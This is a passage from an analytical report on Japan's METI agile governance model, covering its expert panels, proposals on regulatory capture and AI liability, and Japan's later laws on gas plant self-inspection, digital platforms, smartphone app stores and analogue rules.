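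In its second report, METI called for public, open agencies where experts and stakeholders from many fields could do this work. It pointed to Japan's Digital Architecture Design Center, which opened in May 2020 to put governance of governance into practice, and to a council launched that October to help choose the fields for such design work. METI's membership list, *Society5.0の実現に向けたデジタル市場基盤整備会議 委員名簿*, shows that the council had 13 members. Eight were chairs or presidents of companies, including NEC, NTT, Yahoo Japan and Hitachi. Hitachi's chair also led Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The other five members were two professors, two people from public research bodies and the governor of Hiroshima, with no one representing a consumer group or trade union.

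### Who wrote the model

The Study Group drew on a wider range of expertise than the council. Of the 37 people on METI's list for January 2022, 20 worked at universities or research institutes, 10 at companies and three at law firms. The other four came from the accounting firm PwC, an association of financial technology companies, the Digital Architecture Design Center and a non-profit that promotes collaboration between industry and universities. Like the council, the group lacked a consumer organisation, and no trade union or civil-liberties group was on the list either.

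Some members had also worked on the project inside METI. Keita Nishiyama had led the METI bureau that ran the Study Group. Habuka, who drafted the reports as an official, was attending as a member by December 2022, according to METI's *Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第18回 議事録* (2022). By then he was a professor at Kyoto University and chief executive of a company called Smart Governance. Members who come from the ministry bring useful experience but do not add new interests to the group.

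Members spoke up for people who were not at the meetings. In October 2019, one told METI that it was odd to call the draft "human-centred" and leave individuals and communities off the list of stakeholders. Another comment was that civil society should watch whether companies were misusing AI. The published report gave individuals and communities a role of their own. METI's *第9回 Society5.0における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 議事要旨* (2020) records a chat comment from an August 2020 meeting that warned against letting only those with power or money, such as governments and companies, make the rules.

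These comments show that the experts thought about the public's interests. But a consumer organisation would have contributed more, because it hears from people who have had problems, answers to its own members and can publicly refuse to endorse a result.

Japanese ministries do invite such groups to other panels. Yanagawa also chaired a METI panel on the economy and society of 2050. Its 20 members included the secretary general of Rengo, the national trade union confederation (METI, *産構審 2050経済社会構造部会 委員名簿*). Three of the 13 members of the labour ministry's panel on AI and communication between employers and workers were union officials (MHLW, *技術革新（AI等）が進展する中での労使コミュニケーションに関する検討会 委員名簿*). Unions are more obviously relevant to a panel about work, but METI also listed freedom at work among the goals of agile governance.

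### Capture and experimentalism

Research on *regulatory capture*, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee, suggests that companies would dominate a process like METI's. George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* explains why. Each company may gain a lot from a favourable rule, while the rule costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting.

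Suppose a change to lending guidelines would earn five lenders 1 billion yen in total and cost a million borrowers 2,000 yen each. Together, the borrowers would lose twice as much as the lenders gained. But each lender would gain 200 million yen and can pay staff to attend every meeting, while few borrowers would give up a day to save 2,000 yen. Agile governance could make this imbalance in attendance worse, because frequent reviews require more meetings.

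Ordinary rulemaking provides some evidence for this. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied public comments on rules at several US agencies and found that businesses influenced the final rules more than other commenters did.

Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, told the Study Group's August 2020 meeting that the first report's approach left regulatory capture unresolved, according to METI's minutes. He thought the state had too little leverage to make companies cooperate sincerely, and wanted it to keep ultimate control through liability law. METI acknowledged in its second report that capture might arise in the early stages of a new liability scheme. It expected officials and companies to learn, over repeated cases, which harms companies could have foreseen. This learning depends on companies supplying honest information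 about those cases.

Scholars of *experimentalist governance* are more optimistic about processes like METI's. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin describe such a process in the European Union in *Learning from Difference* (2008). Central and local bodies set provisional goals, and the local bodies choose how to pursue them. In return, the local bodies report their results for comparison with those of other methods. The participants then revise the goals and procedures.

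METI lists peer review as one of several possible checks, whereas Sabel and Zeitlin make comparison a condition of freedom. Comparison would help the regulator assess the bank that blames the economy for its late payments. If similar lenders kept their late-payment rates at 2 per cent through the same recession, the regulator would have good reason to reject the excuse.

Sabel and Zeitlin expect experimentalism to work where nobody knows the best solution in advance and no participant can impose its own. Digital markets often meet the first condition but may fail the second. METI itself wrote that large platforms increasingly decide terms alone and have little incentive to change unless they face legal sanctions or "fatal reputational damage".

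Sabel and Zeitlin discuss using a "penalty default" when participants will not cooperate. This is a threatened rule so unattractive that everyone would rather negotiate seriously. A regulator could threaten to ban automated refusals unless the six lenders share enough data to identify people whom all of them reject. An official who can only convene meetings cannot make that threat, so the experimentalist case for METI's model depends on the state keeping strong legal powers in reserve.

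### METI's answer to unequal power

To strengthen the public's position, METI proposed that companies disclose more information, which neutral organisations could check on users' behalf. It also wanted stronger competition, through enforcement of competition law and rules that let people take their data to another provider. A borrower with a good repayment record at one bank could then show that record to another.

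Online platforms such as Decidim would make it easier to comment on policy. People with a complaint could go to the company, a neutral mediator or a court, preferably online, so that small disputes would be worth pursuing.

These measures would help a person who knows that something is wrong and can go to another lender. They would do less for people whom all six lenders refuse. These people may not know that they share a problem, and competition does not help them if every lender uses the same software. They need an organisation that can collect their cases and has the expertise to argue with the lenders. METI's closest proposal was that government use investment and tax benefits to support the formation of non-profits that could lead their communities.

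Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite went further in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). To counter capture, they proposed giving public interest groups all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the same power to take a company to court. METI's proposals offer some of the information but do not guarantee a seat or the power to sue. Giving consumer groups a seat was clearly feasible in Japan. METI notes that from November 2021 consumer groups joined online marketplaces and government agencies in preparatory meetings for a council on consumer protection, where they discussed guidelines for the marketplaces.

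## Liability, penalties and accident investigation

Agile governance depends on companies admitting what went wrong with their systems, but after a serious accident a company may be safer saying nothing. METI therefore wanted to reform civil liability, criminal penalties and regulation together. Foreign accounts of the model seldom mention these proposed reforms, although they are METI's main answer to the worry that companies will not regulate themselves honestly.

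### Why companies stop at formal compliance

A Japanese company usually faces a fine or a damages claim because it broke a specific duty. An official rule may set the duty, or a court may decide afterwards that the company should have prevented the harm. METI argued in 2022 that a company's best way to avoid trouble under this system is to comply formally with the regulations and do no further risk management. For example, if the maker of an automated excavator discovers a danger that no rule mentions, fixing it costs money and investigating it leaves a record that the maker knew about the danger.

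METI overstated this. A court can find a company negligent even if it followed every regulation, and METI itself listed damages and loss of reputation among companies' existing reasons to manage risk. It also gave no data on how many companies stop at formal compliance. The argument is stronger where nobody can easily say what a careful person would have done.

METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), a later report from the Study Group, discusses a driver whom the Yokohama District Court convicted in March 2020. The driver had become very sleepy while using a driver-assistance system, shortly before a crash that caused death and injury. METI understood the court to assume that drivers must still watch the road and control the car when the system is on. But people tend to be less attentive when a machine does most of the work, and research suggests that even trained airport screeners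 struggle to spot dangerous items that are very rare. If so, punishing drivers will do little to prevent future crashes. Members of the Study Group thought that making the manufacturer pay for everything could also fail, because researchers do not yet know how to design the controls well and manufacturers might give up on the technology.

### What would follow an accident

METI's 2022 proposal starts from *strict liability*, which makes a company responsible for harm whether or not it was careless. It also includes strict criminal liability for those connected with an accident, though whether they were punished would depend on how they behaved afterwards.

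If the automated excavator injures a worker, investigators ask its maker for data and cooperation. They also ask whether the maker could have foreseen the risk. Sensor failure in heavy rain would probably count as foreseeable, so the maker would pay compensation and the case would close.

Suppose instead that the excavator reacted to a signal from a new delivery robot in a way that neither company could have predicted. The maker would not owe compensation, and a public fund would pay the worker. An accident investigation committee would look for the cause, and experts would help work out improvements. The maker would promise to carry them out, and prosecutors would hold back the charge in the meantime. METI modelled this on the *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors suspend a case if the company admits the facts, cooperates and reforms.

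| | Company cooperates and keeps its promises | Company refuses or breaks its promises |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable risk** | It pays compensation and the case closes | Prosecution, large fines and loss of certification |
| **Unforeseeable risk** | A public fund pays the victim, and the case closes once the company has made the improvements | Prosecution, large fines and loss of certification |

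The government would also use investigators' findings to revise laws and certification criteria. An accident could therefore start an outer review, which METI's process does not otherwise assign to anyone.

### Inatani's reasoning

Tatsuhiko Inatani, the law professor who had warned METI about regulatory capture, has explained the legal thinking behind this design in several papers and talks. In *共同規制枠組の実効化に向けた法的責任制度のリ・デザイン* (Inatani, 2020), his slides for the Study Group's August 2020 meeting, he supported co-regulation but warned that it could worsen moral hazard, where companies take more risk when others bear the consequences. He also feared it would create more "moral crumple zones", where the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. He concluded that co-regulation would need a different liability law to work.

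In a January 2024 lecture, *アジャイル・ガバナンス*, Inatani (2024) argued, like METI, that an accident may happen even though nobody was careless. He gave the example of a NASA Mars probe that crashed after its parts, each made correctly, interacted unexpectedly in an unfamiliar environment. He expected such accidents to become a more serious problem as companies connect systems that nobody understands as a whole. In an earlier talk on criminal law, *刑事法 ver. 2.0*, Inatani (2021) called for corporate penalties under which responsible companies would be rewarded for their efforts.

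Another argument concerns access to evidence. In a June 2024 presentation on self-driving cars, *実効的な企業制裁制度の必要性とそのあり方について*, Inatani (2024) pointed out that the manufacturer holds almost all the information about how a car performs. Without it, a victim, insurer or prosecutor cannot prove a defect or negligence. Heavier liability can then backfire by giving the manufacturer more reason to withhold that information, which Inatani calls the "perverse effect" of liability law. A deferred prosecution agreement is meant to reverse this effect by making disclosure the company's best way to avoid a conviction.

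The evidence argument doesn't depend on strict liability. In the same presentation, Inatani summarized earlier discussions that kept the ideas of defect and negligence but tied them to safety standards, which officials would update with data from accidents and near misses. A manufacturer would be liable if its cars crashed more often than the standard allowed. This is a more modest change than METI's 2022 proposal, but someone would still have to measure how often rare accidents happen.

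### Civil liability with an exemption

In 2025 METI made civil liability central to its design and treated deferred prosecution as one option. Its case for strict civil liability is mainly economic. In a negligence case, a judge decides what precautions the company should have taken, and often knows less about the technology than the company does. Under strict liability the company pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to find the best precaution itself. The company would save money by fitting a sensor that costs 50 million yen and prevents 80 million yen of injuries. If the sensor prevented only 30 million yen of injuries, the company would compensate the victims instead and include that cost in its price.

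Strict liability also makes a company pay more when it puts more machines into use. Under negligence law, a company that takes the required care with each machine can run ten times as many without paying for the extra accidents. If two companies must share the damages when their systems interact badly, they have a reason to talk to each other beforehand.

METI would hold companies strictly liable for risks that they know how to control and for risks that they know about but can't yet control. It would exempt them from liability for risks that nobody had recognised. To claim the exemption, a company would have to prove that it had searched for risks properly, following criteria from a certification or standards body.

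The rule resembles negligence, but METI has directly explained the difference. In a negligence case, a court can examine whether the company looked for risks, predicted the harm and did enough to prevent it. Under METI's rule, only the search for risks matters. A company that knew about a risk pays even if it took every sensible precaution, but a company that searched properly and found nothing does not.

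Under this rule, a company that searches harder than the criteria require may discover a risk and become liable for it, when it would have been exempt had it stopped earlier. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to do only the search the criteria require, which is the formal compliance that METI wanted to end. Frequent updates to the criteria would help, but whoever writes them would need to know about new dangers that companies have little reason to look for.

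### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Strict liability works only if the company has enough money to pay. For example, a firm worth 10 billion yen might run a system with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 100 billion yen of harm. The expected harm is 1 billion yen a year, but the firm can lose only the 10 billion yen it has, so its own expected loss is 100 million yen a year. If the accident happens, 90 billion yen of the victims' losses will go uncompensated.

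Suppose that a safety measure costing 300 million yen a year would halve the chance of an accident. It would reduce the expected harm by 500 million yen, so it is worth buying. But the firm's own expected loss would fall by only 50 million yen, so the firm would lose money by buying it.

Compulsory insurance for the full 100 billion yen can correct this. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be 1 billion yen without the measure and 500 million with it. The firm would spend 300 million yen on the measure and save 500 million in premiums. But if the insurer can't tell whether the firm has taken the measure, it will charge the same premium either way.

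| | What the firm saves by taking the measure | Is it worth 300 million yen to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| **No insurance** | 50 million yen | No |
| **Full insurance, premium based on risk** | 500 million yen | Yes |
| **Full insurance, same premium for everyone** | Nothing | No |

With a uniform premium, victims receive compensation, but the firm has even less reason to prevent the accident than it had without insurance. Capping cover at 10 billion yen would not solve the problem either, because the firm could already lose that much.

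Full insurance may also put some firms out of business. If this firm earns 600 million yen a year before paying for safety and insurance, it would lose 200 million yen after paying for the measure and the lower premium. It would have to raise its prices or close. Strict liability is supposed to have this effect, because the firm was profitable only while other people bore most of the risk.

Limited assets also weaken the threat of punishment for lying. Suppose the firm owes 3 billion yen for a smaller accident if it admits it knew of the risk, and nothing if investigators believe it did not. If investigators have a 20 per cent chance of catching a lie, lying costs the firm at most 2 billion yen on average, even if the penalty takes all 10 billion yen of its assets. No fine can make honesty cheaper unless the chance of detection exceeds 30 per cent. METI's design therefore depends on good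 investigators and protected whistle-blowers at least as much as on large fines.

### Insurance, a compensation fund and shared accident data

METI recognised that insurance would help prevent accidents only if insurers could judge each company's risk. An unusually high accident rate might be enough to show that a company is careless about well-understood dangers. For dangers that nobody yet knows how to control, insurers would have to look at how the company manages risk, and perhaps at live data from its systems. METI suggested that premiums could change automatically with this data, as they do in some car insurance. It also wanted penalties for companies that withheld information from insurers.

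The 2022 proposal would have insurers collect accident data and share it through a common hub. Alternatively, a certification body could run the hub and certify only companies that contributed. The hub would also hold reports of near misses. But a company will hesitate to report a near miss if doing so raises its premium, so the hub would need to protect companies that report honestly or collect the data automatically.

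Insurers can't set a sensible premium for a danger nobody has recognised, and such a danger might affect many companies at once. METI therefore proposed a separate compensation scheme for victims when a company is exempt. Private insurers would cover as much as their capital and reinsurance allowed, and the state or a publicly backed body would cover the rest. The Japanese government already reinsures earthquake policies and has a compensation scheme for nuclear accidents. METI did not settle who would fund the new scheme. If taxpayers did, they would subsidise risky products, whereas a levy on the industry would keep more of the cost with the companies that benefit. A few harms from AI might be too large for any such scheme.

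### Leniency, due process and what counts as foreseeable

Critics of deferred prosecution say it lets large companies buy their way out of a conviction. Such companies can afford the lawyers and internal investigators they need to cooperate in the way prosecutors want, and prosecutors may hesitate to seek a conviction against a major employer. US prosecutors made a deferred prosecution agreement with Boeing in January 2021, after two crashes of its 737 Max killed 346 people. In May 2024 they concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, but a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at their request.

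METI acknowledged that copying the agreements alone would not work. In the United States, prosecutors can convict companies easily and seek very large fines, whistle-blowers can earn rewards, and a published manual tells companies what they gain by cooperating. In Britain, a court must approve each agreement. Japan's penalties are much lower. In 2023, Japan raised the maximum fine for a company that bribes foreign officials from 300 million to 1 billion yen, whereas a US court can fine a company twice what it gained or twice the loss it caused.

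METI also cited figures from the law firm Gibson Dunn showing that total US corporate fines have generally risen since 2003, and suggested that the agreements had made enforcement more effective. This is weak evidence, because fines could rise if companies committed more crimes or prosecutors settled more cases, and the figures do not measure whether companies behave better.

The due-process objection concerns companies that did nothing wrong. The 2025 report records a suggestion in the Study Group that deferred prosecution would require severe criminal liability for everyone connected with an accident. A blameless company would then depend on a prosecutor's decision not to charge it, and would have to cooperate to get that decision. METI replies that the law would blame a company for failing to explain an accident and learn from it, rather than for the accident itself, so a company that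 practised agile governance sincerely would face no unexpected punishment.

This reply doesn't justify making the accident a crime. If the real wrong is hiding evidence or refusing to fix a fault, a legislature can criminalize that conduct without punishing blameless companies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which METI cites, comes close to this by letting officials demand safety information and making it risky for a company to withhold it. Another alternative comes from aviation, where international rules require crash investigators to aim only at preventing accidents, not assigning blame, so that people will speak to them freely. METI also wanted people to speak freely, but it would have linked the investigation to a possible prosecution.

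Whether harm is foreseeable depends heavily on how someone describes the accident. Any maker of self-driving cars can foresee that a car might hit a cyclist, but almost none could foresee that a particular update would make the car mistake a cyclist's wet jacket for a reflection from the road. METI's 2025 test avoids some of this argument because its criterion is whether the company searched properly for risks. But an investigator must still decide whether the accident belongs to a risk the company had already found, and the company will want to describe that risk as narrowly as possible.

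### What Japan has enacted

Japan had not adopted the core proposal by late 2026. It had no general strict liability for AI or other digital systems, no compensation fund for unforeseeable AI accidents, and no deferred prosecution agreements of the kind METI described. The plea bargaining that Japan introduced in June 2018 covers help with investigating other people's crimes, not one's own, according to Nishimura & Asahi's *危機管理ニューズレター* (2018). In *下請法(中小受託取引適正化法)改正のチェック・ポイント／日本版司法取引制度の最新動向* (2026), Kimeda, Miyamoto and colleagues at the same firm saw signs of wider use and reform.

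METI itself had become more cautious. In its 2025 report, it attributed many of the criminal-law ideas to comments in the Study Group and noted the influential view that Japan should keep its present system. In the June 2026 slides *Legal Engineering for Software Defined Society(LE4SDS)*, Hiramoto (2026), an official at Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, still listed that report under research, along with work on liability for AI products and on self-driving cars. Japan's AI Act of 2025 did not fill the gap because, as One Asia Lawyers noted in August 2026, it contains no penalties.

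The ministry published guidance on civil liability for AI on 9 April 2026. It had set up a panel the previous August because Japan had no court decisions or settled view on the subject, and companies were hesitating to use AI as a result (METI's *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会の開催について* (2025)). In its slides for the first meeting, the ministry also raised the concern that companies might ignore the government's AI guidelines if nobody knew how following them affected liability.

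Inatani sat on this panel, but its task was much narrower than the reform he had proposed. According to a comment in the minutes of the first meeting, the aim was to apply existing ideas of negligence and causation to AI without changing them, and the courts have the final say. The published *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) therefore clarifies current law. According to METI's summary, it deals mainly with harm to third parties who have no contract with the company, and it applies ordinary negligence and product liability. The full text (METI, 2026) also covers AI agents, problems of proof and international disputes.

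The guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgement from AI that people rely on instead of their own judgement, as the lawyers Shirane and Yasuda explained in June 2026. A speaker at the panel's October 2025 meeting had argued that when a very accurate AI misses something, a court should not automatically find the user negligent for missing it too (METI's *第 2 回 AI 利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025)). The speaker cited the same research about falling attention that METI had used to support strict liability, but used it to support an adjustment within negligence law.

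Japan already had something close to strict liability for car accidents, and the same rules apply to self-driving cars. Under a 1955 law, whoever operates a car for their own purposes must compensate people it injures, unless they can prove that they took care, that someone else was at fault and that the car had no defect. Insurance is compulsory, though the compulsory policy pays at most 30 million yen for a death. The injured claim first against the operator, who may know nothing about the software. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but then faces the problem of evidence that Inatani described.

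Japan has also made evidence easier to obtain. Since 2020, self-driving cars have had to carry devices that record how the system operates, and the police can ask for the data. Since April 2023, companies that run driverless services have needed a permit and a designated supervisor, who must alert the emergency services and police after a crash. In *意見書*, a written opinion for a government panel on self-driving cars, Inatani (2024) proposed going further by reviewing whether the concepts of negligence and defect suit AI that behaves probabilistically, and by reforming liability and penalties alongside the safety rules.

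## How the model has worked in Japanese law

Japan has not adopted METI's liability reforms, but it has tried other parts of the model in law. Some gas plant operators inspect their own plants, large digital platforms report to METI every year, and ministries have revised thousands of old rules about paper and physical presence. Companies can also apply to test a business that existing law might not allow. Japan has governed AI separately, mainly through guidelines.

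None of these cases is a clean test of the model. The eight-year plant scheme dates from 2017 and the business trials from 2018, before METI had described agile governance, though METI later cited both in support of it. Most of the cases also involve hazards that were already understood, such as gas leaks, or companies with statutory duties. Good results would suggest that companies can choose sound methods under legal supervision, but they would be much weaker evidence about voluntary rules or dangers that nobody has identified yet.

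### Gas plants that inspect themselves

A plant covered by the High Pressure Gas Safety Act must in principle shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since a 1996 amendment, sites with enough expertise have been able to get certified to do their own inspections in place of the prefecture's. On 1 April 2017, METI added a higher level, usually called "super certification", for sites with advanced monitoring technology and risk management.

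Tetsuya Nozawa described the benefits in a 2019 article on the first two refineries to become super-certified, both owned by the oil company JXTG. A super-certified site can run for up to eight years without stopping, compared with four under ordinary certification. It can design its own inspection methods and make more small changes to its equipment without a permit. It must still inspect its equipment, but it can do so while running.

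In December 2023, a new scheme with two levels, A and B, began to replace the old certificates. METI explained in March 2026 that a site needs commitment from top management, a system for managing risk, suitable monitoring technology and protection against cyberattacks. Level A requires risk management as good as a super-certified site's, and level B requires the ordinary standard.

Under the old certification process, the High Pressure Gas Safety Institute of Japan, a specialist body, examined every application before the minister decided. According to METI's slides from December 2021, super certification required one or two years, 500 to 1,000 pages of documents and about 4.5 million yen in fees, and many companies hesitated to apply. METI proposed to end the institute's automatic role and examine applicants itself. Some members of its advisory committees objected that officials could not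 judge a company's ability from a simple screening.

Under its revised plan, METI would inspect every new applicant with a panel of outside experts and consult the institute where necessary. A site with a good record would need only a document review and an interview to renew its certificate. METI also questioned whether the state had built up enough capacity to inspect plants, because it had left every application to the institute. Britain's financial regulator had a similar problem before 2008, when it relied on banks' procedures and had too few staff to challenge the banks' judgement.

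The number of certified sites rose only from 83 in December 2021 to 85 in March 2026. About a third of the 85 were at the top level, 18 with super certification and 9 with the new level A. Certifications under the new scheme rose from 7 in fiscal 2024 to 16 in fiscal 2025, but some of these sites were replacing an old certificate. More will have to switch, because METI stops accepting applications under the old scheme on 20 December 2026.

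### What the plants' safety record shows

METI's accident figures show no obvious harm from certification. Japan had 44 serious high-pressure gas accidents in the ten years before METI's 2021 review, six of them at certified sites. The 2011 earthquake caused two of the six. Only one, in which a worker suffocated in a tank yard in 2020, happened after super certification began. But METI did not compare certified sites with similar uncertified ones, so these figures cannot show that certification made plants safer. The national totals, which Ehime Prefecture gives as 703 accidents in 2019 and 795 in 2023, cannot show this either because they combine every kind of site.

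There are also too few super-certified sites to measure a rare harm. Even if all 18 had held the certificate since April 2017, they would have had about 160 years of combined operation by March 2026. With no serious accidents in that time, an analyst could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the annual rate was below about 1.9 per cent per site. That limit is higher than the rate for all certified sites, which was about 0.7 per cent (6 accidents in roughly 830 site-years). A plant that started an eight-year run when the scheme opened could have finished it in April 2025 at the earliest.

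Legal violations are easier to count, if someone reports or discovers them. METI's 2021 slides list 24 violations at certified sites over ten years, though METI issued a correction to this material in May 2022. Ehime Prefecture confirmed 67 violations between April 2011 and March 2021 at just one of those sites, Taiyo Oil's refinery in Shikoku. METI must therefore have grouped together violations that the prefecture counted separately. The company had altered equipment without permission and failed to report a gas leak.

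The refinery had the expertise to inspect itself and a legal duty to report, yet the prefecture confirmed the earliest violations about ten years after they occurred. In September 2021 the prefecture ordered the refinery to revise its safety rules and follow them. In September 2025 METI certified the refinery at level B. That may reflect improvement, since applicants now need a system for complying with the law, but the certificate alone does not show that the plant is running more safely.

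### Platforms that report on themselves

The law closest to METI's design is the Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, in force since February 2021. Under it, METI designates the largest companies in three markets. In 2025 it reviewed the online shopping malls of Amazon, Rakuten and LY Corporation, the app stores of Apple and Google, and the advertising businesses of Google, Meta and LY. It also designated TikTok that June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry order designating TikTok* (2025).

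A designated company must disclose its main terms, set up procedures for dealing fairly with the businesses that use its platform, and send METI an annual report that includes a self-assessment. The minister publishes a review after hearing from an expert panel. The company must then "voluntarily and actively strive" to improve, according to METI's *Evaluation of Transparency and Fairness for Specified Digital Platforms Compiled* (2025). This is a form of "comply and explain" in which the company explains its conduct to the government, but the minister's recommendations leave the company to decide what to change.

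METI's office for this work had only seven staff in March 2025, excluding managers and people who worked one day a week, according to the ministry's evaluation of the act. In 2025 the expert panel picked two or three themes for each company and checked them mainly through two rounds of written questions. As a rule, it held no hearings, because it thought writing suited technical and sensitive subjects better.

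METI's *2025年度特定デジタルプラットフォームの透明性・公正性に関する経済産業大臣による評価* (2025) is the fourth review of shopping malls and app stores and the third of advertising. In METI's survey, roughly 70 per cent or more of the businesses using the platforms said that conditions such as disclosure and terms had improved since the act. One panel member thought critical problems of transparency and fairness had almost disappeared. Another said that the reviews had not yet examined in depth how platforms use data or favour their own services.

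Some companies changed their practices. Apple added staff who answer developers directly in Japanese. Amazon began showing sellers their risk of suspension as a number. Google cut the number of testers required for an app from 20 to 12 after developers complained, but the change was worldwide, so the Japanese review may have had little influence on it.

The number of complaints a company reports in its self-assessment depends heavily on how it defines a complaint. Rakuten's count rose from 10 to 144 when it included comments made to its call centre and other desks. Apple's rose from 4 to 342 when it added appeals against decisions such as removing an app. LY had reported only 8 complaints about its shopping mall, while METI's own advice desk received 166 enquiries about LY. METI could see that LY's definition was too narrow because it did not rely on the company's report alone.

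Other problems remained. About 40 per cent of Amazon's sellers were unhappy with how it decided whether to accept returns. When websites appealed against Google's decision to stop placing advertisements on them, Google reversed it in 85 per cent of cases. Google did not count how many of the reversed decisions had been mistakes, so neither it nor METI could tell whether its screening was improving.

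Newspaper publishers, who depend on digital advertising, were also dissatisfied. In a November 2025 opinion on a draft of the review, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association acknowledged some progress but said the gap between platforms and publishers remained. It pointed out that METI had been unable to confirm how Meta was managing its Japanese business.

The 70 per cent figure is a reasonable sign that dealing with the platforms became easier. But it measures businesses' opinions, and METI had no comparison group of platforms outside the act. METI concluded that the platforms still had much more bargaining power than their users and that the state had to stay involved through enforcement.

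### From disclosure to prohibition

METI had also raised the issues of fees and self-preferencing with the app stores, and its full 2025 review followed up on its comments from the year before. But a developer who dislikes a fee gains little from a clearer explanation if they have no other practical way to reach iPhone users. Apple and Google have more than 90 per cent of the Japanese market for smartphone operating systems, according to a January 2026 editorial in The Japan News, *New Smartphone Law Takes Effect*.

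In 2024 Japan passed a smartphone software competition law that prohibits specific conduct. The law, fully in force since 18 December 2025, forbids designated companies from blocking other app stores, other payment systems and links to outside websites. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the competition authority, enforces it and can impose surcharges of 20 per cent of the relevant sales. App stores will move from METI's annual review to this law, while online shopping malls and advertising stay under the transparency act.

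The new law keeps some of the older method. Apple and Google must file compliance reports, and the JFTC published the first ones in February 2026 rather than opening an investigation at once, as MLex's *Apple, Google compliance reports disclosed by Japan antitrust agency* noted. In its guidelines, the JFTC also asks the companies to explain why their fees are reasonable given what developers get in return. In April 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that the reports did not properly explain the reasons for the fees or how the companies calculated them.

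The second reports describe support for other app stores and lower Google Play fees, according to MLex's *Japan publishes second Apple, Google smartphone-law compliance reports* (2026). Few developers seem to be using the new options, though. In July and August 2026, eight trade bodies, including the Japan Online Game Association (JOGA), surveyed app companies. JOGA's *Apple、Google の新規約（スマホ法施行後）の利用状況アンケートの集計結果のご報告* (2026) reports 34 answers from 30 companies.

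| Option | Not using it on iPhones | Not using it on Android |
|---|---|---|
| Another app store | 94% | 94% |
| Another payment system inside the app | 91% | 91% |
| A link to an outside payment page | 85% | 88% |
| Text about outside payment, without a link | 59% | 65% |

Cost was the main reason respondents gave for not using other payment systems or linking out from their apps. Of the 31 who did not use another payment system, 22 saw no saving in fees, and one said that Apple still took 26 per cent. Of the 29 who did not link out from their iPhone apps, 22 said Apple's fee was too high. The most common reason for not using alternative app stores was that they had too few users.

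The sample is small, and the trade bodies are campaigning for links without fees. They admitted that only companies willing to answer took part. But about two-thirds of the respondents already took payments on outside websites, so one would expect them to use the new options first.

Many respondents asked for more precise rules. Ten of the 34 said Apple had objected to links that were already in their apps before the law took effect, and nine of the ten removed the links. Several said they could not predict what Apple or Google would treat as steering customers to an outside shop, and wanted the JFTC to publish examples of what is legal. Because the law's goal was open-ended, these developers had to depend on how the companies it was meant to restrain interpreted it.

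Japan's move to prohibitions for app stores may have been a case of learning. Under METI's model, people should change the division of roles when one part is not working, which METI calls governance of governance. Japan did this for app stores and kept the lighter method elsewhere. But the change took almost five years from the start of the transparency act. The law might also have come without METI's reviews, because Japan could follow the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which already imposed similar prohibitions.

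It seems that annual reviews helped to identify problems but could not make a dominant company give up revenue. If so, disclosure failed as a remedy for market power. The prohibitions in the stricter law that replaced this approach have not solved the problem either, at least in their first eight months, and the government still has to enforce them.

### Rules about paper, presence and visual inspection

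The widest official use of agile governance began in November 2021, when the government set up a committee on digital, regulatory and administrative reform. That December it adopted a set of Digital Principles for these reforms, including "agile governance". Ministries then searched the law for "analogue" rules, such as those requiring people to inspect bridges by eye, stay at a workplace or submit floppy disks.

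By 30 September 2025, the review had covered 12,205 provisions in laws and official notices, according to the Digital Agency, which coordinates it. The review found that 4,043 provisions needed no change and 8,162 did. Work was complete on 8,017 of the provisions that needed change, or 98 per cent.

| Type of rule | Examined | Needed change | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 3,546 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
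| On-site audit | 161 | 141 | 141 |
| Periodic inspection | 1,495 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Staff permanently present or assigned full-time | 1,371 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Training in person | 627 | 597 | 585 |
| Notices displayed on paper | 1,119 | 865 | 780 |
| Documents viewed in person | 1,748 | 1,291 | 1,280 |
| Floppy disks and similar media | 2,095 | 1,034 | 1,034 |
| Other requests from business | 43 | 43 | 39 |

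This is an impressive amount of administrative work, and it addresses METI's original complaint that laws prescribed outdated methods. But the changes counted as "completed" differ greatly. In July 2023 the agriculture ministry amended its standard for laminated timber to allow digital technology in grading, which had relied on the human eye. The health ministry kept a rule under which the Japanese Society for Radiation Oncology visits certain hospitals to survey them, but issued a notice allowing the necessary checks to also take place by email or online meeting.

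Other changes were smaller. Late-night entertainment businesses must take steps to stop customers from causing a nuisance, and in March 2024 the police issued a notice allowing them to use web cameras alongside staff patrols. The cameras may give a business better information, but it still needs someone to patrol. A provision on drone flights near important buildings counted as complete without a new notice, because officials had already decided that a similar aviation rule did not need one.

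The 98 per cent figure therefore measures the share of rules officials have dealt with. It does not show how many inspectors now use sensors or whether the sensors find as many faults. METI's model would require checking the faults found, since the aim is to keep bridges and buildings safe by whatever method works.

The government has also tried to stop new analogue rules from accumulating. After a trial with bills for the 2023 Diet session, the Digital Agency began checking planned legislation against the principles, and it found no such rules in the bills for the 2024 extraordinary session, according to its *Efforts to review analog regulations*. This regular check is closer to agile governance than a single clean-up of old law, but it covers only a fixed list of outdated methods, not whether a law's goal is still right. In September 2026, the agency stopped updating its public dashboard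 of the review.

Several people who developed METI's model were now overseeing the review. Tatsuhiko Inatani chaired the agency's six-member panel at a December 2025 meeting, and he and three other members had belonged to METI's Study Group. Chizuru Suga, who had headed the METI division that ran the Study Group's secretariat, attended as a Digital Agency official. Their experience probably helped spread the idea across government, but many of the people judging its progress had also helped create it.

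### Business trials and METI's case survey

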